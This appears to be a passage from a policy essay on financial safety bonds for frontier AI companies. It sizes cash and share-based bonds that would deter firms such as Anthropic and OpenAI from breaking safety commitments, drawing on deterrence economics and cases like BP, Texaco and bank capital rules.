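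None of these amounts reaches 3% of $1.5 trillion. That is weak evidence about how much a frontier developer could post, because the companies in the table were worth far less than Anthropic and no law required them to post more.

BP's trust is the best guide to what a company can bear. BP was worth roughly $180 billion before its well blew out in April 2010, and the trust came to about 11% of that. The same share of Anthropic would be more than $160 billion. But BP's operations had produced about $28 billion of cash in the previous year. BP also had three and a half years to pay, putting in $5 billion in 2010 and agreeing to add $1.25 billion a quarter after that. It suspended its dividend and sold oil fields to free up money. Anthropic has no dividend to suspend, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion.

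The German fund is larger, but several utilities paid for it. E.ON, the biggest contributor, put in about €10 billion. In return for a surcharge of about 35% on the expected cost of storing the utilities' waste, the government took over the risk that storage would cost more. A safety bond would not give an AI company that kind of protection, and BP's trust did not limit what BP owed.

Most of the security in the Philip Morris case was a promise to pay. An Illinois judge had ordered the company to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and at first set the appeal bond at $12 billion. Philip Morris warned that it might go bankrupt. Dozens of state attorneys general supported a smaller bond, because the company owed their states billions of dollars a year under an earlier tobacco settlement and might have stopped paying. The judge then accepted the $6.8 billion package.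 The Illinois Supreme Court threw out the judgment in 2005.

AI companies have creditors with a similar interest. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion over the life of their contracts, largely regardless of how much computing Anthropic uses. A bond would put victims ahead of these suppliers, so the suppliers would have good reason to lobby for a small bond.

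### Texaco v. Pennzoil

In January 1984 the oil company Pennzoil believed it had a deal to buy part of Getty Oil. Texaco made a higher offer and bought all of Getty. Pennzoil sued Texaco for interfering with its contract, and in November 1985 a Texas jury awarded it $10.53 billion, then the largest verdict in American history.

Texaco wanted to appeal, but Texas law let Pennzoil start seizing its property in the meantime unless Texaco posted a bond for the full judgment, with interest and costs. The United States Supreme Court later put the required bond at more than $13 billion and accepted that Texaco could not have posted it. Texaco was profitable and had about $35 billion of assets, but these were mostly oil fields, refineries and pipelines. It could not sell a third of them in a few weeks, and no group of sureties would guarantee so much on its behalf.

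A federal court in New York stopped Pennzoil from collecting and let Texaco post $1 billion instead of the full bond. The Supreme Court overturned that order on April 6, 1987, holding that the federal court should not have intervened in the Texas case. Six days later Texaco filed for bankruptcy, which protected its property from seizure by Pennzoil without requiring a bond. The companies settled in December for $3 billion, less than a quarter of the full bond.

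Texaco could pay the $3 billion and stay in business. The size of the bond and the short time Texaco had to post it did more to bankrupt the company than the amount it finally paid. Legislators concluded that courts should not be able to demand such large sums, and in 2003 Texas capped appeal bonds at the lesser of $25 million and half the defendant's net worth.

Texaco had to find the money for its bond after a ruinous verdict, when lenders already doubted that it would survive. A regulator could ask an AI company for a safety bond earlier, while investors are still eager to buy its shares, and could let the company build it up over several years.

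### What banks keep at risk

Large banks show that private companies can keep hundreds of billions of dollars at risk when the law requires it. JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, had about $345 billion of shareholders' equity at the end of 2024. Equity is what would remain for shareholders if the bank paid all its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators required JPMorgan to hold core capital, the most dependable part of its equity, equal to about 12% of its risk-weighted assets, or more than $200 billion. The bank held well above that minimum and still made a profit of about $58 billion that year.

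However, a capital requirement is different from a bond. It limits how much of its lending JPMorgan can finance with debt. The shareholders' money goes into loans and securities that earn a return, and the bank does not hand it to a regulator or keep it in a separate account. If the bank breaks a rule, it may pay a fine, but it does not forfeit its capital. If its capital falls too low, it has to restrict dividends and share buybacks.

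A similar rule would do little for the victims of an AI disaster unless it also specified which assets the company had to hold. Anthropic already finances itself largely by selling shares. A company could meet a capital requirement with chips, prepaid computing and the value of its models, which claimants could not easily turn into compensation. The rule would have to require cash or government securities, which would make it more like a bond and more expensive.

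Banks also had a long time to build up their capital, mostly by retaining profits. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators phased in higher requirements over several years. The comparison therefore better supports a large bond for an established, profitable developer, such as Alphabet, than one for OpenAI.

### A $50 billion bond by three yardsticks

A $50 billion bond would be only 3.3% of Anthropic's value at the offer price. If Anthropic raised the money by selling new shares at $83, it would issue about 600 million shares, and existing shareholders would own about 3% less of the company. They would keep most of the value they gave up, because the bond belongs to the company until it breaks its promise. By this measure, companies can post more than trivial sums. The bond would be larger than any in the table, and Anthropic's investors put in more than twice as much in November.

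The bond is tiny compared with the worst harms. It would cover 0.3% of Gil Friedman's $16 trillion figure for the coronavirus pandemic. All of Anthropic's estimated cash would cover 1.6%, and even its whole value at the offer price would cover only about 9%. These companies could not plausibly grow enough to change that soon. The bond would cover a much larger share of the damage from smaller disasters. It would pay for 40% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, or for 50 disasters at the $1 billion threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

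The yearly cost of the bond is much smaller than the bond itself, because the company keeps the interest. If B is the size of the bond, k the return that the company could have earned on the money elsewhere and r the return on the collateral, then

yearly cost = B × (k − r)

Suppose the company could earn 12% on its money and the bond holds government securities that pay 4%. Posting the bond then costs $4 billion a year, which is about 5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the October rate, or three weeks of its computing payments for the coming year. A 1% chance each year that a regulator wrongly takes the whole bond would add an expected loss of $0.5 billion a year.

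The result depends heavily on k. Forlini notes that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had to buy $50 billion less computing to post the bond, the lost revenue could be far more than $4 billion. But a company with $131 billion in the bank was evidently not spending every dollar it could raise. As long as chips and electricity are scarcer than cash, the money would otherwise sit in securities similar to those in the bond, and posting it would cost Anthropic little beyond the loss of a reserve for bad times. The 12% may also be too high because shareholders demand that return for the risk of investing in AI, and they should accept a lower one on the part of their investment that sits in government securities.

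OpenAI has no such reserve to spare. A $50 billion bond is two and a half times what it is trying to raise, so k for OpenAI would be the value of the computing it had to give up, or the cost of raising much more from investors. Paying in instalments, as BP did, would help, but $12.5 billion a year for four years is still more than a quarter of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. If a regulator set the same bond for every developer, it would cost the financially weakest the most and could leave the market to companies that already have the money.

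## Sizing the bond to the gain from breach instead of the harm

A bond too small to pay for a catastrophe can still make a company keep a promise, as long as breaking the promise would cost the company more than it gains. Skipping a safety test might be worth a few billion dollars to a developer, and the richest developers could easily post a bond of that size.

### The smallest bond that deters

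The calculation goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from anything else they could do with their time. He writes the offender's expected utility as

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the chance of conviction and U measures how much the offender values each sum. For a company that cares only about expected money, this reduces to Y − pf. In the case of a bond, the company gains G by breaking its commitment and loses the forfeited sum F with probability p. Breaking the commitment does not pay if

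pF ≥ G, or F ≥ G/p

If a breach would earn the company $2 billion and give it a 50% chance of losing its bond, a $4 billion bond is enough to offset the gain, whether the breach risks $10 billion of damage or $16 trillion.

Current penalties fall far short of this. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Model Republic. Even if the state caught every violation, that penalty would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

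The condition assumes that the company keeps its gain even if someone catches it. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, studied police officers and other enforcers who might take bribes. In the version of their model that the economist Ben Olken sets out in *Corruption Lecture*, an enforcer who is caught loses the bribe as well as the job. If the company likewise enjoys G only when it escapes detection, a smaller bond will do:

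F ≥ G(1 − p)/p

The saving is always G, so the $4 billion bond in the example falls to $2 billion. A regulator could try to achieve this saving by making the company hand over whatever it earned from the breach. But the regulator could not take back what the company's researchers had learned by using a model before they should have, so the larger bond is safer.

The bond has to be larger if the regulator sometimes takes it by mistake, because keeping the promise then protects less of the money. If a company that breaks its promise loses the bond with probability p, and an honest company loses it with probability e, the bond has to be at least G/(p − e), where G is the gain from breach. With p at 30% and e at 10%, the minimum is five times the gain, compared with 3.3 times if the regulator never took a bond wrongly.

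### Profits that depend on good standing

Becker and Stigler proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would have a good job to lose. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, put higher pay and bonds into one model, in which a worker caught shirking forfeits a bond and has to take a job at the ordinary wage. For an AI company, let V be the future profit that it would lose if caught, on top of the bond. The condition becomes

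p(F + V) ≥ G, or F ≥ G/p − V

Each dollar of future profit at stake reduces the required bond by a dollar. If being caught would drive away customers worth $3 billion in profit, the company in the example would need to post only $1 billion. A broken promise could also make it harder to recruit staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for.

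Olken describes two studies that support the general idea. In an Indian public works programme, officials stole less from one type of project when they expected to be able to steal more from another type later, presumably because they did not want to lose that opportunity. In Buenos Aires hospitals, better-paid purchasing officers obtained lower prices during an anti-corruption drive, but only in its later phase, when auditing had eased. Good pay deters little corruption if nobody is checking, and it adds little if checks are so strict that even badly paid officers behave.

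V may be small for AI companies. When Anthropic dropped its best-known safety commitment in February 2026, its annualized revenue was $14 billion. By late May it was $47 billion, according to *Anthropic* by PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes (2026). Revenue might have grown faster had the company kept the commitment, and customers may forgive an announced policy change more readily than a secret breach. Still, a regulator would be unwise to reduce a bond by much on the grounds that the company has a reputation to protect.

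A large bond also gives power to whoever can take it. Becker and Stigler suggested charging enforcers an entry fee to offset their higher pay. As Olken points out, the state would then be tempted to dismiss people without cause. Giving the money to someone else does not remove the problem. Dickens and colleagues imagine an employer who can send a worker's bond to the Red Cross. The employer gains nothing from the donation, but can still threaten it to demand longer hours or lower pay. A government that could take $50 billion from an AI company could use the threat to win concessions unrelated to safety. This is a reason to have a court or independent panel decide whether the company forfeits its bond.

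### Why the bond needs a margin

A bond of exactly G/p makes keeping the promise and breaking it equally attractive, so a regulator who slightly underestimates the gain G loses the whole deterrent effect. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, give the example of someone who would gain $1,000 from a harmful act. If a court sets liability equal to the gain but estimates the gain at $950, the person commits the act and keeps $50, even if it does $200,000 of harm. A court that based liability on the harm could underestimate it by half and still deter the act.

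They also calculate the effect of court errors for a million people whose gains, and the harms they cause, each vary from $1 to $100. When the court's estimates are wrong by no more than a dollar, penalties based on the gain lose 32% of the benefit that an error-free system would produce, while penalties based on the harm lose less than 1%. Even if the estimate of harm can be wrong by as much as $25, the loss is only 4%.

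Another advantage of penalties based on harm is that they influence whether people take up an activity at all. If a company always pays for the harm it causes, it goes ahead only when its gain exceeds the harm. If it always had to surrender its gain, it would never go ahead, even with something that did far more good than harm. A safety bond avoids this problem because the company keeps its profits if it meets its commitments. But like a negligence rule, a bond gives the company no reason to hold back a model that meets every commitment and is still too dangerous to be worth releasing.

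Polinsky and Shavell assume that wrongdoers can pay for the harm they cause, which a frontier company could not do after a pandemic. But their suggested compromise suits such a company. They would charge the estimated gain plus enough extra to cover a likely underestimate. Setting the bond too high is a smaller mistake than setting it too low. At the 8% yearly cost used earlier for Anthropic, a bond $2 billion larger than necessary costs the company about $160 million a year, whereas a bond slightly too small costs nearly as much as an adequate one and may deter nothing.

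### Skipping a 90-day wait

In November 2026 Anthropic CEO Amodei called for a legal waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow a process in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check them. Technology writer Michael Parekh's *AI* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could become longer.

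Suppose the longer wait becomes law and a company the size of Anthropic posts a bond on it. If the company complies, its next model is delayed by the full wait, and some customers move to rivals. G is the revenue it would keep by skipping the wait. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $11 billion every 60 days. The table assumes either 10% or 30% of that revenue goes to rivals. Customers might return as soon as the new model appears, or they might stay away for two years.

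| Wait and revenue lost | Gain from skipping it (G) | Bond needed if p = 0.9 | Bond needed if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, 10% lost during the wait | $1.1 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 90 days, 10% lost during the wait | $1.7 billion | $1.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 90 days, 10% lost for two years | $13.6 billion | $15.1 billion | $45.3 billion |
| 90 days, 30% lost for two years | $40.8 billion | $45.3 billion | $136 billion |

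A $50 billion bond would be enough in every case but the last, where the company loses nearly a third of its revenue for two years and has a 70% chance of getting away with a breach. The estimates count lost revenue as lost profit because Anthropic owes most of its computing bills whether or not it has the customers. Over two years it could probably cut some costs, which would make G smaller. Revenue growth would make G larger, and by late October Anthropic's revenue was already running at about $20 billion a quarter.

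The stock market provides a weak check on these numbers. Anthropic has delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors do not seem to have expected Anthropic to lose many customers over a short delay, although the shares were also rising that week because the company was joining an index.

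The table also shows how much the required bond depends on p. Becker finds that because catching offenders is expensive, if they care only about expected money, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish those few enormously. That works only if the punishment can grow without limit. At a 1% chance of forfeiture, even the $1.7 billion gain would require a $170 billion bond. Dickens and colleagues show that when bonds are capped, an employer has to pay workers more, watch them more closely, or both.

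Closer monitoring could save an AI company money by reducing the bond it has to post. In the last row, raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 reduces the bond by about $91 billion. At a yearly cost of 8%, that saves the company roughly $7 billion a year, enough to pay for many inspectors. Becker also shows that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment. A company close to insolvency can behave the same way, because its shareholders keep the gains from a gamble while its creditors bear much of the loss.

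A p of 0.9 would probably require outsiders working inside the company. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to that of employees. They could presumably see whether a new model was being used too early. A commitment to wait a fixed number of days is also easier to check than most safety commitments. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it had classed as highly capable at cyberattack and defence. Critics argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI's actions were public, but, as Model Republic notes, no independent body existed to rule on whether they breached the framework.

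Discovering a problem is also different from proving a violation, as Olken found in an experiment on Indonesian road-building. Telling villages that a government audit was certain, rather than 4% likely, reduced the share of road spending that went missing from about 28% to 19%. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which were rarely enough to punish anyone. The auditors did not check hiring, and project heads' relatives became more likely to get jobs on the projects. An AI company watched closely on one commitment might similarly cut corners on another.

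### The pause that Anthropic promised in 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. According to a Carnegie Endowment primer on such commitments, Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development if that was necessary to keep its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version without the unilateral promise to pause.

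Suppose that in 2023 Anthropic had somehow posted a bond equal to its entire value, which investors reportedly put at about $4 billion that May.

| Date | What happened | Anthropic's value | A $4 billion bond as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if necessary | About $4 billion | 100% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the unilateral promise | $380 billion | 1.1% |
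| June 2026 | Anthropic prepares to list its shares | $965 billion | 0.4% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic sells shares to the public | About $1.5 trillion | 0.3% |

No larger bond would have been possible in 2023, but by February 2026 Anthropic could have forfeited all of it and come out ahead if it expected keeping the promise to cost more than about 1% of the company's value. Its revenue was about to grow from $14 billion to $47 billion a year in just over three months. A pause that delayed this growth by one quarter would have cost it roughly $8 billion in revenue, twice the bond. Setting the bond later in 2023 would have made little difference. Investors were discussing a value of about $18 billion by the end of that year, and a bond of that size would still have been less than 5% of the company's value in February 2026.

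The example also shows that the contract has to cover changes to the promise and count early withdrawal as a breach. Anthropic rewrote its policy openly, so the chance of detection was 100%, but the company would have gotten the full bond back if it covered only breaches of the current policy. Companies might respond by offering bonds only on undemanding promises. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy the law and kept its detailed commitments in the voluntary document.

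Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not believe this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. A bond would have added to that pressure, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced the company to choose between pausing and forfeiting the bond. Someone outside the company would therefore need to run the tests that trigger the commitment.

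A regulator could stop a bond from shrinking in this way by indexing it, for example to the company's value. A bond of 10% of Anthropic's value would have been $0.4 billion in 2023, $38 billion in February 2026 and $150 billion in November. But Anthropic would then have had to add $112 billion between February and November, almost as much as it received from its share sales in November. A company could avoid raising that much cash by pledging its own shares, since their value rises with the company's.

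Revenue may be a better index for a cash bond. Auditors can check it, and it does not jump by a third in a week the way Anthropic's share price did. A bond of one quarter's revenue would have risen from $3.5 billion in February 2026 to about $20 billion in October. The regulator should probably not return money when revenue falls, since a company that is losing customers has more reason to take risks to win them back.

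### Where the limit returns

Sizing the bond to the gain from breach helps only while that gain is well below the company's value. If Anthropic posted all of its roughly $249 billion in cash, which it could not do and still pay its bills, a 90% chance of forfeiture would deter breaches worth up to $224 billion, or 15% of the company's value at the offer price. With a 30% chance of forfeiture, the limit falls to 5%. With a $50 billion bond, the limit is 3% at a 90% chance of forfeiture and 1% at a 30% chance.

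Falling behind in AI could cost more than that. In June 2026 Rolfes estimated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its $965 billion value. In his middle scenario, it has revenue of $250 billion to $350 billion and is worth $550 billion to $875 billion. If Anthropic's leaders believed that keeping a safety promise would lower the company's value from $965 billion to that range, G would be between $90 billion and $415 billion. The upper figure is far more than Anthropic could post as a bond. If they believed that the first company to reach some capability would take the whole market, G would be close to the company's entire value, and the bond would again have to exceed its reachable assets.

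G can exceed the company's total value. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mocks Anthropic for "boasting" of a $30 trillion market. Such figures are sales talk, but deterrence depends on what the company believes, and one additional percent of that market would bring in $300 billion a year. The problem is worst for developers that are behind. Suppose a company worth $20 billion thinks that breaking a commitment would raise its chance of becoming worth $1.5 trillion by ten percentage points. Its expected gain is about $150 billion, more than seven times its value. A bond indexed to the company's size would be far too small, and the company couldn't afford one large enough to deter it.

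Some companies may need less deterrence because their leaders care about safety for its own sake. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. A regulator cannot easily predict which the company will do, so it would have to set the bond as if the company put money first.

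G also depends on what rivals do. If they do not wait, a company that keeps its promise falls behind. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave this reason for dropping the pause, saying that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". If every developer posts a bond and waits, honest companies no longer fall behind, but a company that cheats gains a lead over the whole field. For a developer with $900 billion of computing commitments, falling behind may matter more than gaining a lead, because it could end in bankruptcy. If so, shared bonds would reduce the temptation to cheat. They would also give rivals a reason to report one another, which would raise p. But if one developer outside the scheme pulled ahead, G would rise for all the others at once, and their bonds might no longer be large enough.

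A bond would cover disasters that happen without any breach only if the company forfeited it whenever harm occurred. Such a bond would need to be much larger, because p would then depend on the chance of a disaster. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, an act earns $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. A $100 penalty due only if the harm occurs costs the wrongdoer an expected $50, too little to deter an act that earns $100.

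This gap widens as the harm becomes rarer. Suppose that skipping the 90-day wait gains a company $1.7 billion and raises the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. A bond forfeited only after a disaster would need to be at least $340 billion to make the company wait, while a bond forfeited for skipping the wait would need to be $1.9 billion if p is 0.9. A company like Anthropic could easily post the smaller bond.

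## Shares that a company forfeits if it breaks its commitment

A company with little cash to spare can promise to forfeit its own shares if it breaks its commitment. At the November offer price, a tenth of Anthropic is worth $150 billion, more than the cash it held in June. Anthropic could promise those shares without selling anything or delaying payments to suppliers.

### The deterrence trap and the equity fine

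Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, showed how a company's wealth can limit a fine even when the gain from a crime is small. Suppose a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime, and the authorities would catch it 8% of the time. To deter the crime, the fine would have to be $12.5 million, more than the company is worth. Coffee called this the "deterrence trap". Even a fine that the company can just afford may lead it to close plants and lay off workers who had no part in the crime, so judges hesitate to impose it.

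He proposed an "equity fine" instead. The court would order the company to issue new shares to a fund for crime victims, and the fund would sell them. The company keeps its cash and can go on paying its workers and creditors, but its existing shareholders own a smaller part of it. The fine can also be much larger than a cash fine, because share prices reflect profits that investors expect in later years. A company cannot yet pay a cash fine out of those profits, and few banks would lend against them.

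Coffee thought the equity fine would be most useful against a young, fast-growing company with little cash and a high share price. OpenAI in 2026 nearly fits that description. It is short of cash, but a tenth of the company would be worth $125 billion at its reported valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

No country seems to have adopted equity fines. Coffee (2022) writes in *Crime and the Corporation* that Scotland and Australia studied them and drafted legislation, while the United States took no steps towards them. According to the Law Society of Scotland, a Scottish expert group recommended equity fines for companies that cause deaths, but the New South Wales Law Reform Commission rejected them because of their effects on people other than the offender. *Equity fines for corporate crime* (2019) argues for reviving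 them.

### From a fine to a bond

Coffee's fine follows a conviction. For a bond, the company would issue the shares beforehand and place them in escrow, which means that an independent agent holds them until a stated condition is met. It could work like this:

1. The company issues new shares to the agent. They carry no votes or dividends while in escrow, so existing shareholders have not yet lost anything.
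2. If someone alleges a breach, a court or outside panel decides whether the company broke its commitment.
3. If it did, the agent transfers the shares to a public fund, and the fund's trustee sells them.
4. If the company keeps its commitment until the end of the term, the agent returns the shares and the company cancels them.

Issuing the shares early avoids a problem that Coffee noticed with fines paid in shares. A company's charter limits how many shares it can issue, and a convicted company might not have enough left. He would let the court raise the limit. With escrow, the company and its shareholders make sure there are enough shares before they have any reason to resist.

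The number of new shares depends on the stake that the fund should end up with. If N is the number of existing shares and s is the fund's stake, the company must issue

N × s/(1 − s)

Anthropic has about 18.1 billion shares, including those it may owe to staff, so it would have to issue about 2 billion more to give the fund a 10% stake. If nothing else changed, the company would still be worth $1.5 trillion, but the value of each share would fall from $83 to $74.70. This loss of value per share, called dilution, would transfer $150 billion from existing holders to the fund.

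Coffee would set the number of shares by dividing the fine by the share price before the indictment. At $83 a share, a $150 billion fine comes to 1.8 billion shares. Dilution would reduce their value to $136 billion, so a regulator that wanted the full $150 billion would have to use the formula above.

The trustee could not sell the two billion shares quickly without lowering their price, because that is about twice the 980 million shares that Anthropic priced for its November listing. A lower price would leave less money to compensate victims, but the existing holders would lose a tenth of the company however much the fund got for the shares.

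The contract should also set the forfeit as a percentage of the company instead of a fixed number of shares. A fast-growing company keeps issuing shares to investors and staff, and each issue makes a fixed number a smaller part of the total. The company can maintain the percentage by issuing more shares into the escrow, which costs it no cash.

### How large a gain the shares can outweigh

A stake in shares grows with the company, so it does not dwindle as the imaginary cash bond from 2023 did. If V is what the company is worth after breaking its commitment, the breach does not pay its shareholders as long as

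p × s × V ≥ G, or s ≥ G/(pV)

where p is the chance of forfeiture and G the gain from the breach. A 10% stake in Anthropic would cover every version of the 90-day wait discussed earlier, including the one that required a $136 billion bond.

Staking shares might also offset much larger gains from breaking a commitment. Suppose again that keeping a promise would lower Anthropic's value from $965 billion to between $550 billion and $875 billion, so that breaking it would gain the company between $90 billion and $415 billion. With a 90% chance of forfeiture, the company would have to stake between 10% and 48% of its shares to offset that gain. With only a 30% chance, it would have to stake 31% to offset the smaller gain, and no stake would be large enough to offset the larger one. Even a company that stakes all its shares can be deterred only from gains worth less than the chance of forfeiture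 multiplied by its value.

This limit matters most for developers that are behind their competitors. The $20 billion company that could gain an expected $150 billion by cheating would have to stake 98% of its shares for the bond to deter it, even if it had a 90% chance of forfeiting them.

Posting shares costs much less than posting cash. If there is a 1% chance each year that a regulator wrongly takes a $150 billion stake, shareholders lose an expected $1.5 billion a year. Under the earlier assumptions, a $50 billion cash bond, a third of that size, would cost about $4.5 billion a year.

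### Who loses the shares

The bond could consist of new shares, or of shares that particular people or companies already own. The table uses values from November 2026.

| Shares at stake | Value | Who loses | Does the loser control the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares giving a fund 10% of Anthropic | $150 billion | All shareholders | Mostly not |
| Anthropic founders' shares | $140 billion | The seven founders | To a large extent |
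| Anthropic employees' options and share awards | Close to $250 billion, less for the unvested part | Employees | Not individually |
| Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI | About $340 billion | Microsoft | No |

With new shares, most of the loss falls on people who have no say. Anthropic's founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At 9% of the company, they would bear $14 billion of a $150 billion loss, or about $2 billion each. Outside investors would bear most of the rest. According to the prospectus, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

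New shares can still deter the founders. They would get 9% of whatever the company gains from a breach and bear 9% of the forfeiture, so they would profit only if shareholders as a whole did. But founders may also want things that don't benefit other shareholders, such as being first to build a very powerful system. Their loss from dilution would then have to outweigh that private gain too.

If only the founders forfeited shares, they would lose as much by giving up a tenth of their holdings, worth $14 billion, as they would if the company diluted all shareholders by $150 billion. Outside shareholders would lose nothing. But $14 billion would pay for much less harm, and the founders would have to agree to stake their own shares or be required to by law.

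Forfeited shares should go to a public fund, because cancelling them would benefit the other shareholders. If Anthropic cancelled all of the founders' shares, each remaining share would represent a stake about 10% larger, and the other holders would gain $140 billion. They would have good reason to watch the founders closely, but also to make false accusations against them.

Employees are a harder case. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. The company could most easily place the unvested part in escrow, since employees do not yet fully own it. Most employees cannot decide when to release a model, but some would be the first to notice a breach. Coffee argues that putting a whole group's pay at risk gives colleagues a reason to stop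 an offender. But after a breach, anyone who reports it triggers the loss of their own shares, and Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each. A scheme that includes employees should therefore let anyone who reports a breach keep their shares.

A strategic investor, meaning one that also does business with the company, would have influence but not control. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic, which normally carry no votes. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's holding in OpenAI at 27% and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's at 26%, but only the Foundation appoints the board. An investor that supplies a developer's computing could threaten to withhold it, which might work better than a vote. But it would probably want a lower price for its shares before agreeing to risk forfeiting them.

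### Evidence from bankers' and executives' pay

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in Britain and the European Union made banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years, so that the banks could cancel the unpaid part if losses or misconduct were discovered. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out a combined $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. They kept that money when the banks collapsed. An AI company's founders could likewise sell their shares before a breach was discovered, unless the shares were already in escrow.

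Owning shares does not by itself make executives careful. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in 2011 that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the 2008 financial crisis, and may have done worse. The executives had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they lost large sums. They had apparently taken risks that looked good for shareholders. A bond changes this incentive because the holder forfeits the shares after a breach, even if the breach has made them more valuable.

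Executives also receive debt-like pay, such as a pension that the company promises to pay from its own funds. They may lose it if the company fails, and it doesn't grow if the share price rises. Rangarajan Sundaram and David Yermack studied 237 large American companies and found in 2007 that chief executives with more of this pay ran their companies more conservatively. Chenyang Wei and Yermack found that when companies first had to disclose these promises, bond prices rose and share prices fell at companies that owed their chief executives a lot, as if investors expected those companies to take fewer risks. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found that banks with more debt-like pay in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better during the financial crisis.

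These studies do not prove that the pay caused the caution, since a cautious board might prefer both pensions and cautious executives. Debt-like pay also makes executives fear bankruptcy, not harm to outsiders. It would therefore help at a developer tempted to gamble because it is running out of money, but would do little at a rich one, where a dangerous release might never threaten solvency.

Forfeiture can also shift misconduct into other forms. Lilian Chan and colleagues found that companies which adopted rules for taking back pay after accounting errors had to correct their accounts less often. But they later found that such companies turned to other ways of improving their reported profits, such as cutting research. Boards can also be slow to act, which is another reason to give the decision to an outside panel. Wells Fargo's board cancelled or took back about $69 million of former chief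 executive John Stumpf's pay, but only after the public had learned that staff had opened millions of fake accounts.

### Shares that AI companies have already set aside

Anthropic has already committed a large block of shares to a public purpose. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a set baseline, so the fund's stake can grow with the company, as a safety bond should.

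But Anthropic owns the fund outright and does not lose these shares if it breaks a promise. Making the existing shares forfeitable would not help much, because shareholders have already given them up and the loss would fall on the causes that the fund might have supported. A bond would have to put at risk something that shareholders otherwise keep.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Canelakes quotes the prospectus as calling these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and breaking a safety commitment would not trigger them. The pledges may also weaken a bond. A founder with $20 billion of shares who intends to give away $16 billion expects to keep $4 billion. If the founder forfeits $2 billion and still gives away 80% of the rest, the founder keeps $3.6 billion, only $0.4 billion less. Because the pledge is revocable, the founder could also give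 $2 billion less to charity and lose nothing personally.

A founder who cares about those charities still loses something, but how much depends on where the forfeited shares go. If the public fund supports similar causes, forfeiture mainly changes who distributes the money. The founder loses more if the money goes to something they would not have chosen.

The founders cannot forfeit shares they have already given away. Sataua notes that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling share votes. If all seven founders gave away that much, they would keep about $2.8 billion of shares, less than 0.2% of the company. A bond on the founders' holdings would have to place the shares in escrow before the founders gave them to charity.

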